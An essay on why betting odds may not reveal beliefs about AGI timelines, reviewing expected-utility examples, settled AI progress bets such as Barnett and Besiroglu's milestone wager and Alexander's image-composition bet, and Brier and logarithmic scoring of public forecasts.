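The odds that believers in short timelines will accept usually understate how likely they think AGI is. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by some date and thinks a dollar would be worth a tenth as much to her if it does. If someone offers her an even $100 bet on AGI arriving by then, her possible gain counts for 0.5 × 0.1 × 100, or 5, and her possible loss for 0.5 × 1 × 100, or 50, so she refuses. She needs to win $1,000 for every $100 she risks. An onlooker who sees her refuse everything below 10 to 1 will conclude that she gives AGI about a 9% chance.

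| Chance of AGI | Value of a dollar if AGI arrives, compared with no AGI | Least she must win per $1 risked | Chance an onlooker would infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | one tenth | $10 | 9% |
| 9% | the same | $10 | 9% |
| 50% | the same | $1 | 50% |
| 20% | four times | $1 | 50% |

The last row could describe a translator who thinks AGI would take her job and leave her badly in need of money. She could accept an even bet on AGI as a kind of insurance while thinking it quite unlikely. The odds she will take depend on both how probable she thinks AGI is and how much the money would be worth to her, so no number of accepted or refused bets on AGI can separate the two.

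The forecaster in the first row should even bet against her own prediction. If she takes the sceptic's side at even odds, she has a 50% chance of winning $100 at its full value to her, and otherwise loses $100 when it is worth little to her. Her audience would think her a hypocrite, although she has told them what she believes. A prepaid bet avoids this problem by giving her the money while she still values it.

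Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives a starker example. A foreigner asks a local expert who will win an election. The expert thinks a certain candidate will win, but considers him such a disaster for her country that she wouldn't care about any payoff from betting on him. In the formula, v1 is zero, so no odds are good enough for her to take the bet. Her refusals would suggest that she thinks he has no chance.

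Another of his examples shows that the size of the prize can change which of two events a person prefers to bet on. A surgeon thinks his wife has a 50% chance of surviving an operation, and would become more cautious about money if she died. Baccelli models this by letting a sum x be worth x to him if she lives and √x if she dies. If the prize is $100, he would rather bet on an event with a 10% chance in which she lives, worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him, than on her death, worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the prize is $9, the two bets are worth 0.9 and 1.5, so he prefers the bet on her death. His beliefs are the same in both cases. Baccelli concludes that choices alone can't solve the problem, and that an observer also needs to know about preferences that no actual choice would show. Someone betting on AI therefore has to explain what he would do with the money in each future, and listeners have to trust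 his explanation.

### Why small stakes don't fix it

The statistician Bruno de Finetti hoped to avoid such complications by keeping the sums small. Winning $10 hardly changes how much a person values the next $10, so he thought small bets would reveal a probability well enough. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found that the bettor's fortune, apart from the bet, must also be independent of the event.

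People who work on AI rarely meet that condition. An engineer might have $1 million if AGI arrives, thanks to her shares, and $100,000 if it doesn't. If a dollar's value to her is inversely proportional to her wealth, a dollar is worth a tenth as much to her if AGI arrives as if it doesn't, which puts her in the first row of the table. Cutting the bet from $1,000 to $1 wouldn't remove this difference, because it comes from her shares.

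Asking for the probability in a different way doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) compares three ways of getting a probability from an expert. In the lottery method, she chooses between a prize if the event happens and the same prize with a known chance. If she has no other stake in the event, the known chance at which she is indifferent is her true probability, even if she dislikes risk. The other two methods are a scoring rule and a promissory note that pays out if the event happens, for which she names a price. Both can distort the answer of someone who dislikes risk even if she has no other stake, though the distortion disappears as the payments approach zero. If she does have another stake, all three methods can give the wrong probability. In the lottery, the forecaster who believes 50% would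 settle on 9%, just as she did with the bet.

The economist Noah Smith argued that one should never judge a bet without knowing the rest of the bettor's finances. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* quotes his reason, which is that the risk of any asset depends mainly on how it relates to the owner's other assets. *Betting odds* (2015) explains two of Smith's own bets. The economist Brad DeLong gave him 50-to-1 odds on inflation going over 5%, and Smith gave the market strategist Patrick Chovanec 25-to-1 odds on the same outcome. Suppose Smith risked $1 against DeLong, and Chovanec risked $1.50 against Smith. If inflation passed 5%, Smith would collect $50 and pay $37.50. If it didn't, he would pay $1 and collect $1.50. Taken separately, the bets imply that he put the chance of high inflation between 2% and 4%, but together they would make him money whatever he thought the chance was.

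Caplan replies in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that normal people compartmentalise, so someone who bets on inflation thinks hard about inflation and very little about how the bet fits with his pension.

He is probably right about most people who bet $50 on an election, but many people who bet on AI timelines do connect the bet with the rest of their lives. Kokotajlo refused to value dollars that would arrive too late, and Remmelt had plans for his winnings that depended on a crash. *Some points on betting* accepts Cowen's point that a big part of anyone's portfolio is in things nobody trades, such as a career. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, Nathan Helm-Burger says he can't afford an impressively large bet on AGI because he gave up a well-paid job in machine learning three years earlier to work on AI safety. That decision probably cost him far more than any bet he has offered, and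 it is better evidence that he takes AGI seriously, though it doesn't show when he expects it.

### Other things that change the price

Helm-Burger offered to bet $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years. He would need to be 91% sure to expect to break even, but he chose 10 to 1 "to make the bet interesting". If the attention from the bet were worth $200 to him whether he won or lost, he would need to be only 73% sure. Marcus and Brundage likewise warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from their odds.

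Dislike of risk has the opposite effect. Imagine that Remmelt's opponent had only $50,000 and that halving his wealth would hurt him as much as doubling it would please him. He would be risking half his money to gain a tenth more, so he should accept only if he put the chance of a crash below 12%, not 16.7%. With $5 million, his threshold would be almost 16.7%. A cautious bettor who accepts therefore shows more confidence than the odds suggest, but one who refuses may still expect the bet to make money on average.

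Small bets avoid this problem but may not be worth the trouble. In December 2024, the economist Scott Sumner wrote on Econlib that he had given Donald Trump a 75% chance of winning that year's election when betting markets, as he recalled, had it at 60% to 65%. A $100 bet at those prices had an expected profit of only $15 to $25, which he didn't think was worth the bother of opening an account. He had also given Trump a 50% chance of winning the popular vote, against 25% to 30% in the markets, so a $100 bet on that had an expected profit of $67 to $100. A $10,000 bet would have had an expected profit in the thousands, so the bother of opening an account does little to explain why he didn't bet that much. Sumner's other reasons are that he and his wife share their money, she wouldn't enjoy seeing him lose it on a political bet, and winning wouldn't change their lives.

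He also wouldn't trust a stranger to pay. He knows he would pay if he lost, so betting against someone less reliable lowers his expected gain. Suppose he has a 60% chance of winning an even $100 bet, but a losing opponent pays only 75% of the time. He collects $100 in 45% of cases and pays $100 in 40%, so his expected gain falls from $20 to $5.

An offer to bet can also be a sign that the other person knows more than you do. A reader of an Econlib (2021) post by Caplan recalled making three or four bets with his brother as a teenager, each on something he was 100% sure about. He lost them all, and learned that his brother was probably right whenever he was willing to bet. In a bet on AI, Ana, whose estimate is 30%, should normally accept if Carl offers his $300 against her $100. But if Carl works at a leading laboratory and has seen its unreleased models, his offer might lower her estimate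 to 20%, below the 25% she needs to break even, and she should refuse. Her refusal would be honest, but she should also stop giving 30% as her estimate.

Some people object to betting itself and refuse every bet, whatever probability they assign to the outcome, so their refusals reveal nothing about their beliefs about AI. *Accepting Betting* (2013) is a blog post by a man who grew up Quaker and used to answer any challenge with "I don't bet". He no longer believed in God and saw a strong case for bets as a tax on bullshit, but still thought that religious advice might contain generations of experience. Refusals can also be uninformative for legal reasons, since private bets are illegal in some places and courts in many others won't enforce them.

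### Does refusing show insincerity?

In his 2021 post, Caplan argued that refusing to bet at all shows that "deep down, you know that you don't know what you're talking ...". Elsewhere he compares a normal person who won't bet to a weasel.

The simple formula supports Caplan up to a point. Anyone who has a definite probability and values money equally in both cases can find a worthwhile side at almost any odds. If someone refuses both sides at all odds, something else must be stopping them. They may have no real probability in mind, as Caplan suspects, but the annoyances Sumner lists could also make them refuse. One reader of Caplan's post suspected that willingness to bet in policy debates, where the sums are usually small, depends largely on how much people dislike risk.

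Caplan has a better answer to people who say that a sincere believer would buy shares instead of betting. Share prices may already reflect the believer's view, in which case shares offer him no special profit, but he can still profit by betting against someone who disagrees. For example, even if Nvidia's share price already reflected an expectation that AI revenue would hold up, Remmelt's opponent had an expected gain of $3,800 from their bet.

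The most famous refusal in this field came in 2022, when Elon Musk did not respond to a bet on AGI. He had said that he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029, and Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake, and other experts raised the pool to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet alongside Kapor and Kurzweil's. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) reported "not a word from Musk." The Next Web (2022) called him "the world's richest blusterer" and said the experts wanted him to back his prediction with money.

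Marcus's offer was a weak test of what Musk believed. Musk had over $200 billion, so $500,000 was to him roughly what 25 cents is to somebody with $100,000. At an 80% chance of winning an even bet, his expected gain of $300,000 would have been equivalent to 15 cents. He would also have risked quite a lot of his reputation, and the bet would have given Marcus publicity whoever won. Silence was therefore sensible for Musk whether or not he believed his 2029 date. It does show that he wasn't willing to be held to that date on Marcus's terms.

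The other difficulty is those terms, which included converting "arbitrary" mathematical proofs, a word that Marcus and Brundage later dropped. A person can expect AGI by 2029 and still doubt that it will be able to do this. If Musk had given AGI an 80% chance and thought that an AGI would have a 60% chance of meeting the terms, his chance of winning would have been only 48%, and he should have refused an even bet without changing his forecast. Alexander's refusal of deBoer's bet is a clearer case, because Alexander had a later date in mind and offered to bet on that.

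Sometimes the terms do fit the claim. Samo Burja, a writer on institutions, said on a podcast that he would bet on AGI coming in perhaps 20 to 50 years but not in the next five, and Helm-Burger's offer covered those five years. Burja would risk $100 to win $1,000 if AGI didn't arrive. If he gave AGI even a 20% chance of arriving that soon, he would expect to gain $780. Read literally, a refusal would mean that he thought AGI within five years was more than 91% likely, which would contradict what he said on the podcast. Even someone exaggerating his scepticism should accept odds that good, so a refusal would mostly be evidence about his attitude to the bet, such as doubts about its terms. Helm-Burger had suggested a Metaculus question as the criterion, and a reader complained that this didn't make clear how the bet would be decided.

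Another reason for a very confident sceptic to avoid long odds is that the judge may misread the criteria and wrongly rule that AGI has arrived. Suppose the sceptic gives AGI a 0.05% chance, or 1 in 2,000, of arriving within ten years. If there is a 1% chance of a mistaken ruling, his chance of losing is about 1.05%, and he shouldn't risk more than about $94 to win $1. He can therefore refuse a critic's challenge to risk $1,000 to win $1 and still believe his estimate. A bet can't show whether a sceptic's estimate is 0.05% or 0.5% unless the judge's chance of error is far below 1%.

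A challenger can answer several of these objections by letting the other person set the terms. A forecaster who dislikes a benchmark can choose another measure, one who dislikes gambling can publish a probability, and one who fears default can name a friend to hold the money. If the forecaster still won't commit to anything that could turn out wrong, Caplan's suspicion becomes much more plausible. The strength of this evidence also depends on the forecaster's social circle. In *Why Do Bets Look Bad?*, Hanson observes that in most social circles, offering to bet on a claim earns it little extra respect. Economists who read Caplan's blog will notice when a fellow economist won't bet, but a civil servant who turns down a $1,000 wager on AGI may only be doing what colleagues expect.

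## How settled bets turned out

On 9 April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against short timelines. They were answering *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), a post urging the leaders of effective altruism (EA), a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk, to raise an alarm. The post's author had read a week's worth of new AI papers and thought there was a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. A day after the offer, the author retracted the call for an alarm as rash but stood by the claims about AGI.

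In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2022) listed seven milestones and bet that AI would reach at most one by the deadline. The last column gives Barnett's assessment, written shortly before he conceded.

| Milestone | What would count | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Above 80% in every subject | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
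| A giant training run | 10^30 calculations, or $1 billion of computing at cloud prices, for one model | Computing was doubling every six months, which would be enough if it continued |
| MATH, high school competition problems | Above 90% without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
| APPS, programming problems | Above 80% of the competition-level ones at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
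| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | A gold medal, on questions not in the training data | Gold may be easier than he had been told |
| A household robot | Washes dishes and puts them away reliably, at close to human speed | Still looked like a good prediction |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

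They offered one bet at even odds for 1 January 2026 and another at 3 to 1 in their favour for 1 January 2030. Tomás B. took the 2026 bet, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet and put up $1,500 against their $500.

To break even on average, Barnett and Besiroglu needed a 50% chance of winning the 2026 bet and a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet. Barnett said he expected to lose the 2030 bet but thought it worth taking. These views are consistent, because if he gave himself a 40% chance of winning, for example, his expected gain was $300.

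Their opponents didn't need to think any one milestone likely. If each independently had a 23% chance of happening by 2026, the chance of two or more happening was about 50%. Helm-Burger needed a 75% chance of two or more by 2030, which required a 34% chance for each. If the milestones tended to arrive together, each would have needed a somewhat higher chance.

### Did the bet test the claim?

Several readers complained that the terms didn't contradict the post. One of them roughly agreed with the post and still wouldn't have taken the bet. Suppose a reader gives dangerous AI a 30% chance by 2030 and is sure that at least two of the milestones would come with it. To reach the 75% that Helm-Burger needed, she must also give two milestones a 64% chance if AI doesn't become dangerous by then, which she can easily doubt while believing the post.

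Barnett replied that the milestones fell far short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should consider them very likely. He wrote that he would be baffled if AGI were imminent while AI still couldn't drive a car or wash the dishes. But his critics were imagining just that. An AI could attack financial systems or computer networks without handling physical objects, and the retracted post predicted that danger would come from extremely good software engineering, with little improvement in how well AI understood the physical world. Of the seven milestones, only MMLU and APPS seemed likely in that scenario, though its author was still willing to take the even bet.

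Other readers thought Barnett and Besiroglu had conceded too much. They argued that anyone who asks for even odds against two such achievements by 2026 already has short timelines. Barnett denied this, because he saw a huge gap between AI that does well on benchmarks and AI that reshapes the economy. He also said that good bets about timelines are very hard to write, and invited his critics to try.

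### From MATH to the concessions

Progress came first on the MATH benchmark, where the best score Barnett knew of when he made the bet was 6.9%. Within three months, Google announced Minerva, a language model trained for mathematics, which scored about 50%.

Barnett then downloaded the problems, which he hadn't done before betting, and found that many could be solved by plugging numbers into a formula. He also learned that the 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and that nobody had fine-tuned a bigger one for the test. He concluded that MATH was surprisingly easy, rather than that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics, and brought his median date for AGI forward by only a few years. An opponent replied that existing models must then have had abilities nobody had measured, which was also a reason to expect faster progress. That seems right, since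 someone who underestimated what 2022 models could already do would probably also put the date of AGI too late.

Barnett now gave himself a 50% chance of winning the 2026 bet and a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet. At those probabilities, his expected profit on each bet was zero.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and readers began to declare the bet over. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the terms required 80% in each subject, and OpenAI hadn't published the separate scores. One reader thought that a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer would meet the condition for a giant training run. Barnett pointed out that the terms referred to the cost of training one model, not the price of the machine. He didn't want years of these arguments, so he conceded both bets and paid on 16 March, although he thought he hadn't strictly lost yet. Besiroglu didn't concede until 23 December.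 One of the winners accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if the world turned out unexpectedly well.

These two results reflect a change of mind, because nobody ever had to rule on whether the milestones had been met. The change looks sound. In February 2025, play-money traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026* gave the pair an 8% chance of having won the shorter bet if they had let it run, and 2% for the longer one. Later that year, a forum reader counted the benchmark and mathematics milestones as met and the robot and Tesla milestones as still unmet. A formal ruling could still have been difficult, because the terms excluded models that had seen the test questions, and in 2024 researchers reported signs that models had seen MATH. Readers disagreed about that evidence because the researchers had changed the numbers in the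 problems, which can also make them harder for people.

Barnett was shocked by how poorly he had reasoned about almost every milestone. He was also surprised that more people hadn't bet against him, since anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen the mistakes. Another reader wondered whether the lack of takers was evidence of what people with short timelines really believed. Barnett gave them the benefit of the doubt, because the weaknesses were hard to see without looking at the test questions. On Manifold, he said he lost because he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones and because his timelines were "simply too long".

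### Alexander's five pictures

In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI would learn to draw what people asked for. Image models at the time had trouble with compositionality, or combining the parts of a description correctly. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix this. Vitor thought a fix would require real understanding of the world, which might be as hard to achieve as AGI.

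They agreed on five prompts, including the fox, a llama with a bell on its tail and a stained-glass raven with a key in its mouth. On 1 June 2025 they would ask the best available model for ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts each produced at least one picture that was correct in every detail. Gwern would settle any dispute.

Three months later, Alexander (2022) claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google had let him try its Imagen model, and he judged that it got three of the five pictures right. Imagen would not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he counted a robot in a little hat as an attempt at a farmer. Commenters objected, and evaluators at Surge AI, which labels data for AI developers, passed only the cat in the top hat. They thought the llama's bell looked more like a globe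 and the basketball was too orange. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, tells the rest of the story:

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
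| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

Even with fixed prompts, the judging was partly subjective. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a LessWrong post from late 2024, gives Imagen 3 four passes for what seem to be the same pictures, with only four attempts per prompt. The disagreement was apparently about the fox's lipstick. In the final round, Gwern accepted an orange-looking ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

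Allowing ten attempts per prompt also made the test easier. A model that draws a scene correctly only one time in fifteen has about an even chance of getting it right at least once in ten attempts. Alexander came to think the judges had been right to fail the earlier models, which had partly succeeded by coincidence. GPT-4o produced all five scenes on the first try, but it still failed when he asked for a single picture combining a fox in lipstick, a red basketball, a newspaper with a given headline and a raven holding a key.

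In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Gary Marcus accepts that Alexander won on the terms of the bet, but not that the win shows AI has solved compositionality. The failed picture gives Marcus some support. Vitor was clearly wrong that these prompts needed a breakthrough on the scale of AGI. Alexander had expected the problem to disappear within months, but by his own scoring the models took two and a half years to pass three prompts. He still won because the bet's deadline was generous.

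### Caplan's midterms

In January 2023 Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest midterm exam in labour economics, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D (Barnett, 2023, *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*). Caplan thought that at least 95% of new technologies badly disappoint their promoters, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently. Barnett, who was then losing a separate bet against AI progress, took the optimistic side in a bet with Caplan.

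*AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023) sets out the terms of a bet between Caplan and Barnett. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, and grade its answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A on at least five, and otherwise loses $500. He can appeal to Alex Tabarrok if he thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair. Barnett paid his $500 at the start, so in this bet Caplan, the sceptic, holds the money.

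GPT-4 retook the same exam about three months after ChatGPT's D and scored 73, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan (2023), in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, admits that he wouldn't have expected regular As even by 2029. He had predicted a C that year, a B in three years, and a mixture of As and Bs by the deadline. At first he suspected that the training data included his blog post with the suggested answers, but friends assured him that it didn't. In April he gave GPT-4 a new exam, and *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it scored 74 out of 90, where 50 was enough for an A.

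He didn't concede in March, because he gave himself a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck. That estimate is reasonable if the AI has roughly a 90% chance of an A on each exam, since it would then get fewer than five As on six exams about 11% of the time. He also noted that waiting helped him because inflation was eroding the value of what he would have to repay. By February 2025, Manifold's traders put his chance of winning at 7%.

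### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the olympiad

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expects more sudden jumps. In 2021 they spent hours looking for something to bet on, partly because Christiano was tired of hearing that reality kept surprising people like him. Yudkowsky answered that he found it easier to foresee where AI would end up than what it would do from year to year, which makes a near-term bet hard to write.

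Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky found one question on which their probabilities differed, whether AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano is usually quoted as giving it below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. They staked their reputations rather than money. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a system that had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal.

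The result supports Yudkowsky's probability estimate more than his view that AI progress comes in sudden jumps. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had solved four of the six problems and reached the silver standard. Someone who expected steady progress could have predicted gold in 2025 from that result, although hardly anybody had predicted it in 2021.

Daniel Litt conceded his bet with Besiroglu about mathematics papers. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the terms, under which Besiroglu would win if, within five years, AI could write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for $100,000 or less each. The odds were 3 to 1 in Besiroglu's favour, so he needed a 25% chance of winning to break even on average.

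### Bullish claims that failed

In 2024, programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company, HOC, would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematics, as competently as he could. This definition is much narrower than most, but Jessica Taylor still grades the prediction false. She names nobody who accepted the offer, and if nobody did, he lost no money. Taelin gave no odds, so we can't infer from the offer what probability he had in mind. In 2025 he predicted that AGI would more likely than not come in 2026.

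Several of the other failed predictions Taylor lists were about benchmarks or mathematics, where the optimists have generally done well. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions, during 2025, but none did. Another expected a score of 75% that year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, but the best model reached 37.2%. A third predicted that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement.

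Crowds made the same kind of mistake. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters together gave a final probability of about 90% that Surge AI would declare Alexander the winner by the end of 2023. DALL-E 3 fell one prompt short of winning him the bet. Vitor had a reason to distrust Alexander's optimism in 2022. He reminded Alexander of his 2020 expectation that language models would reach 100 trillion parameters by about 2022, and no such model had appeared.

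Optimists who lost an accepted bet on AI are harder to find, and the best-known case dates from 1968. That year, the Scottish chess champion David Levy bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. The pot grew to £1,250. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating the strongest program of the day. A computer first beat him in 1989, about eleven years after the researchers' deadline.

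| Parties | Claim and deadline | Terms | Result | Who was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu against Tomás B., 2022 | At most one of seven milestones by 1 January 2026 | $500 each | Conceded in March and December 2023 | Optimist |
| Barnett and Besiroglu against Helm-Burger, 2022 | The same by 1 January 2030 | $500 against $1,500 | Conceded in March and December 2023 | Optimist |
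| Alexander against Vitor, 2022 | AI draws three of five scenes by 1 June 2025 | $100 each | Early claim rejected in 2022, won in June 2025 | Optimist |
| Barnett against Caplan, 2023 | As on five of six midterms by 30 January 2029 | $500 each, Barnett's prepaid | GPT-4 got an A in March 2023, Caplan didn't concede then | Leaning to the optimist |
| Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021 | AI able to win IMO gold by 2025 | Above 16% and below 8% | Gold standard reached in July 2025 | The more optimistic number |
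| Besiroglu against Litt, 2025 | Top-journal papers at $100,000 or less within five years | 3 to 1 in Besiroglu's favour | Litt conceded | Optimist |
| Taelin, 2024 | His company has AGI by the end of 2025 | Offer of up to $100,000, no odds | Didn't happen | Sceptics |
| Metaculus forecasters, 2022 | AI wins Alexander's bet in 2023 | About 90% | Didn't happen | Sceptics |
| Levy against AI researchers, 1968 | No computer beats him at chess by 1978 | £1,250 in all | Levy won in 1978 | Sceptic |

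"Optimist" here means only the side that expected faster progress. Yudkowsky is anything but cheerful about it.

### How much to learn from one result

Take a reader who, before the olympiad, thought it equally likely that Yudkowsky or Christiano had the better understanding of AI progress. Yudkowsky said 16% and Christiano 8%, so a gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view. The medal therefore doubles the odds in his favour from 1:1 to 2:1, and the reader moves from 50% to

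0.5 × 0.16 / (0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.08) = 67%

If no AI had reached gold, the reader's estimate that Yudkowsky was the better guide would have fallen only to 48%, because both men had said that AI would probably not reach it. A reader who started at 10% would rise to 18% after the actual result, so one correct forecast at these odds should interest a doubter but not convince him.

For the same reason, Barnett's defeat in the 2030 bet is limited evidence against his view of AI. He thought he would probably lose, so even someone certain of his defeat gave it less than twice the probability he did. The defeat therefore can't quite double the odds against his view. His early concession is more informative, since he evidently hadn't expected the evidence to turn against him within a year.

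The bets in the table aren't independent evidence. GPT-4 prompted Barnett's concession and got the A on Caplan's exam in the same month. Most of the other wins also shared a cause, as companies trained larger models with more computing and better methods. For a reader who already expected this to continue, each further benchmark result should change his estimate very little. If he instead treated five results as independent and worth 2:1 each, they would multiply to 32:1 and move him from 50% to 97%.

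### Why the optimists' lead is partly an illusion

An optimist can win a bet early, but a sceptic usually has to wait for the deadline. For example, ten bets might each cover a different milestone with a deadline of 2030. If three milestones are reached by 2026 and two more by the deadline, the optimists will lead 3 to 0 among the bets settled by 2026, but the final score will be 5 to 5.

Barnett and Besiroglu's longer bet and Litt's were both due to run to 2030, but the sceptics conceded years early. The optimists could not have lost either bet yet, so a fairer count would include only bets whose deadlines have passed. From recent years, that leaves Tomás B.'s bet, Alexander's and the olympiad bet, which are too few for a useful percentage. Taelin's offer and the Metaculus forecast also reached their deadlines, and the sceptics were right about both.

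The bettors also chose what to bet on. Sceptics tend to pick tests that current models fail badly, and AI companies work hard to improve on those tests. Barnett relied on what MATH's creators had said about its difficulty. Vitor accepted prompts that Alexander had written. Litt and Caplan are experts in the subjects they bet on, but this doesn't make them good at judging how quickly a machine will learn them. Different bettors, or questions drawn at random from the two sides' disagreements, might have produced a different score. The score also leaves out bets that nobody accepted. If Taelin had found an opponent, the optimists would have lost at least one expensive bet.

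### Benchmarks and the economy

Nearly everything in the table concerns how AI performs on tests. When a reader told Barnett that his concession should make him accept the retracted post's forecast of danger by 2029, he refused. He said his median date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved in two years from about 2030 to 2025, while his median for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047.

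In *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett (2022) defines the transformation as world output growing by more than 30% in a year, measured from its previous peak, or something equally significant. He had concluded from ChatGPT that language models could reason better than he had thought, and he also expected companies to spend far more on training. But he allowed for three to ten years of delay from regulation, for unrelated catastrophes, and for a 15% chance that he was fundamentally wrong. The single most likely year in his forecast was around 2035, well before his median, because these possible delays stretch the later part of the forecast. He added that AI could be dangerous long before it had such an effect on growth.

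According to Taylor, by 2025 he expected events until around 2029 to look roughly like *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress. But he didn't expect US growth to pass 15% in any year before 2030, or the share of people in the labour force to fall by half. He had lost a bet on benchmarks but kept most of his doubts about the economy, which the bet's result doesn't contradict.

One of Caplan's readers had similarly objected that an AI's ability to pass midterms has economic value only to students who want to cheat. Some commercial bets have also gone badly for the sceptics, such as Remmelt's on an AI crash, but high revenue for AI companies is far from explosive growth across the economy. The bets directly on growth, MacAskill's with Moll and Caplan's with Karnofsky, have years to run. Caplan could pay Barnett for the midterm bet in 2029 and still collect from Karnofsky in 2045.

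## Scored forecasts and public track records

Caplan's bets with Barnett and Karnofsky will produce two results in 22 years. A forecaster who publishes probabilities for fifty smaller questions can have fifty results by the end of the year without needing an opponent.

The usual grade for such forecasts is the Brier score. If q is the published probability, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

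Brier score = (q − o)²

A forecaster's score is the average over all his questions. Lower is better, and anyone can get 0.25 by saying 50% every time. In *Track record*, Paulo de Vries grades his own dated forecasts this way, on subjects from AI benchmarks to the weather. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Written as a penalty, it is −ln of that probability, which is 0.51 if he said 60% and 4.61 if he said 1%.

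Suppose Ben privately believes AGI is 60% likely by the end of 2028. The table gives the average penalty he should expect for each probability he might publish. The last column uses a cruder rule, the absolute difference between forecast and outcome.

| Ben publishes | Brier | Logarithmic | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 60% | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0.480 |
| 80% | 0.280 | 0.778 | 0.440 |
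| 99% | 0.392 | 1.848 | 0.402 |
| 100% | 0.400 | infinite | 0.400 |

On the Brier and logarithmic scores, he does best by publishing what he believes. On plain distance he does best by publishing 100%, so a contest that used it would reward exaggeration. If p is Ben's belief, his expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Nothing he publishes can change p(1 − p). The rest, (q − p)², is a fine for publishing something other than his belief.

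The scoring penalty works like a series of small bets. If Ben raises his published figure from 60% to 61%, his score improves by 0.0079 if AGI arrives and worsens by 0.0121 if it doesn't. That bet breaks even at a probability of 60.5%, so if Ben believes the probability is 60%, he should decline it and accept all the similar bets below 60%. An onlooker can therefore learn as much from one published number as from dozens of accepted and refused bets, provided Ben cares more about his score than about attention.

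A forecaster is well calibrated if events he calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If half of 100 events happen, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't separate likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose another forecaster says 80% for fifty of the events, of which 40 happen, and 20% for the other fifty, of which 10 happen. She is just as well calibrated, but her Brier score is 0.16 instead of 0.25 (lower is better) because she can tell which events are more likely.

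### Skill or luck

Suppose a certain kind of event happens 70% of the time. One forecaster always says 70% and her rival always says 60%. After ten questions, she has the better score only if at least seven of the events have happened, which has a 65% chance. Her average lead is 0.01 per question, but luck typically moves the difference by about 0.09 per question. They would need about 340 independent questions before her expected lead was twice the typical effect of luck. Against a rival who always said 40%, she would need only about 37.

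Skill is also hard to tell from luck in real contests. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports four quarterly contests in which professional forecasters and AI bots answered the same questions. The bots trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 8.9 in the fourth. The fourth-quarter margin of error ran from 18.8 points behind to one point ahead, so that result alone could have been luck. The bots then trailed by 17.7 and 20.0 points in the first two quarters of 2025, which left little doubt that the professionals were better at the time. Their lead is no longer clear, because an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

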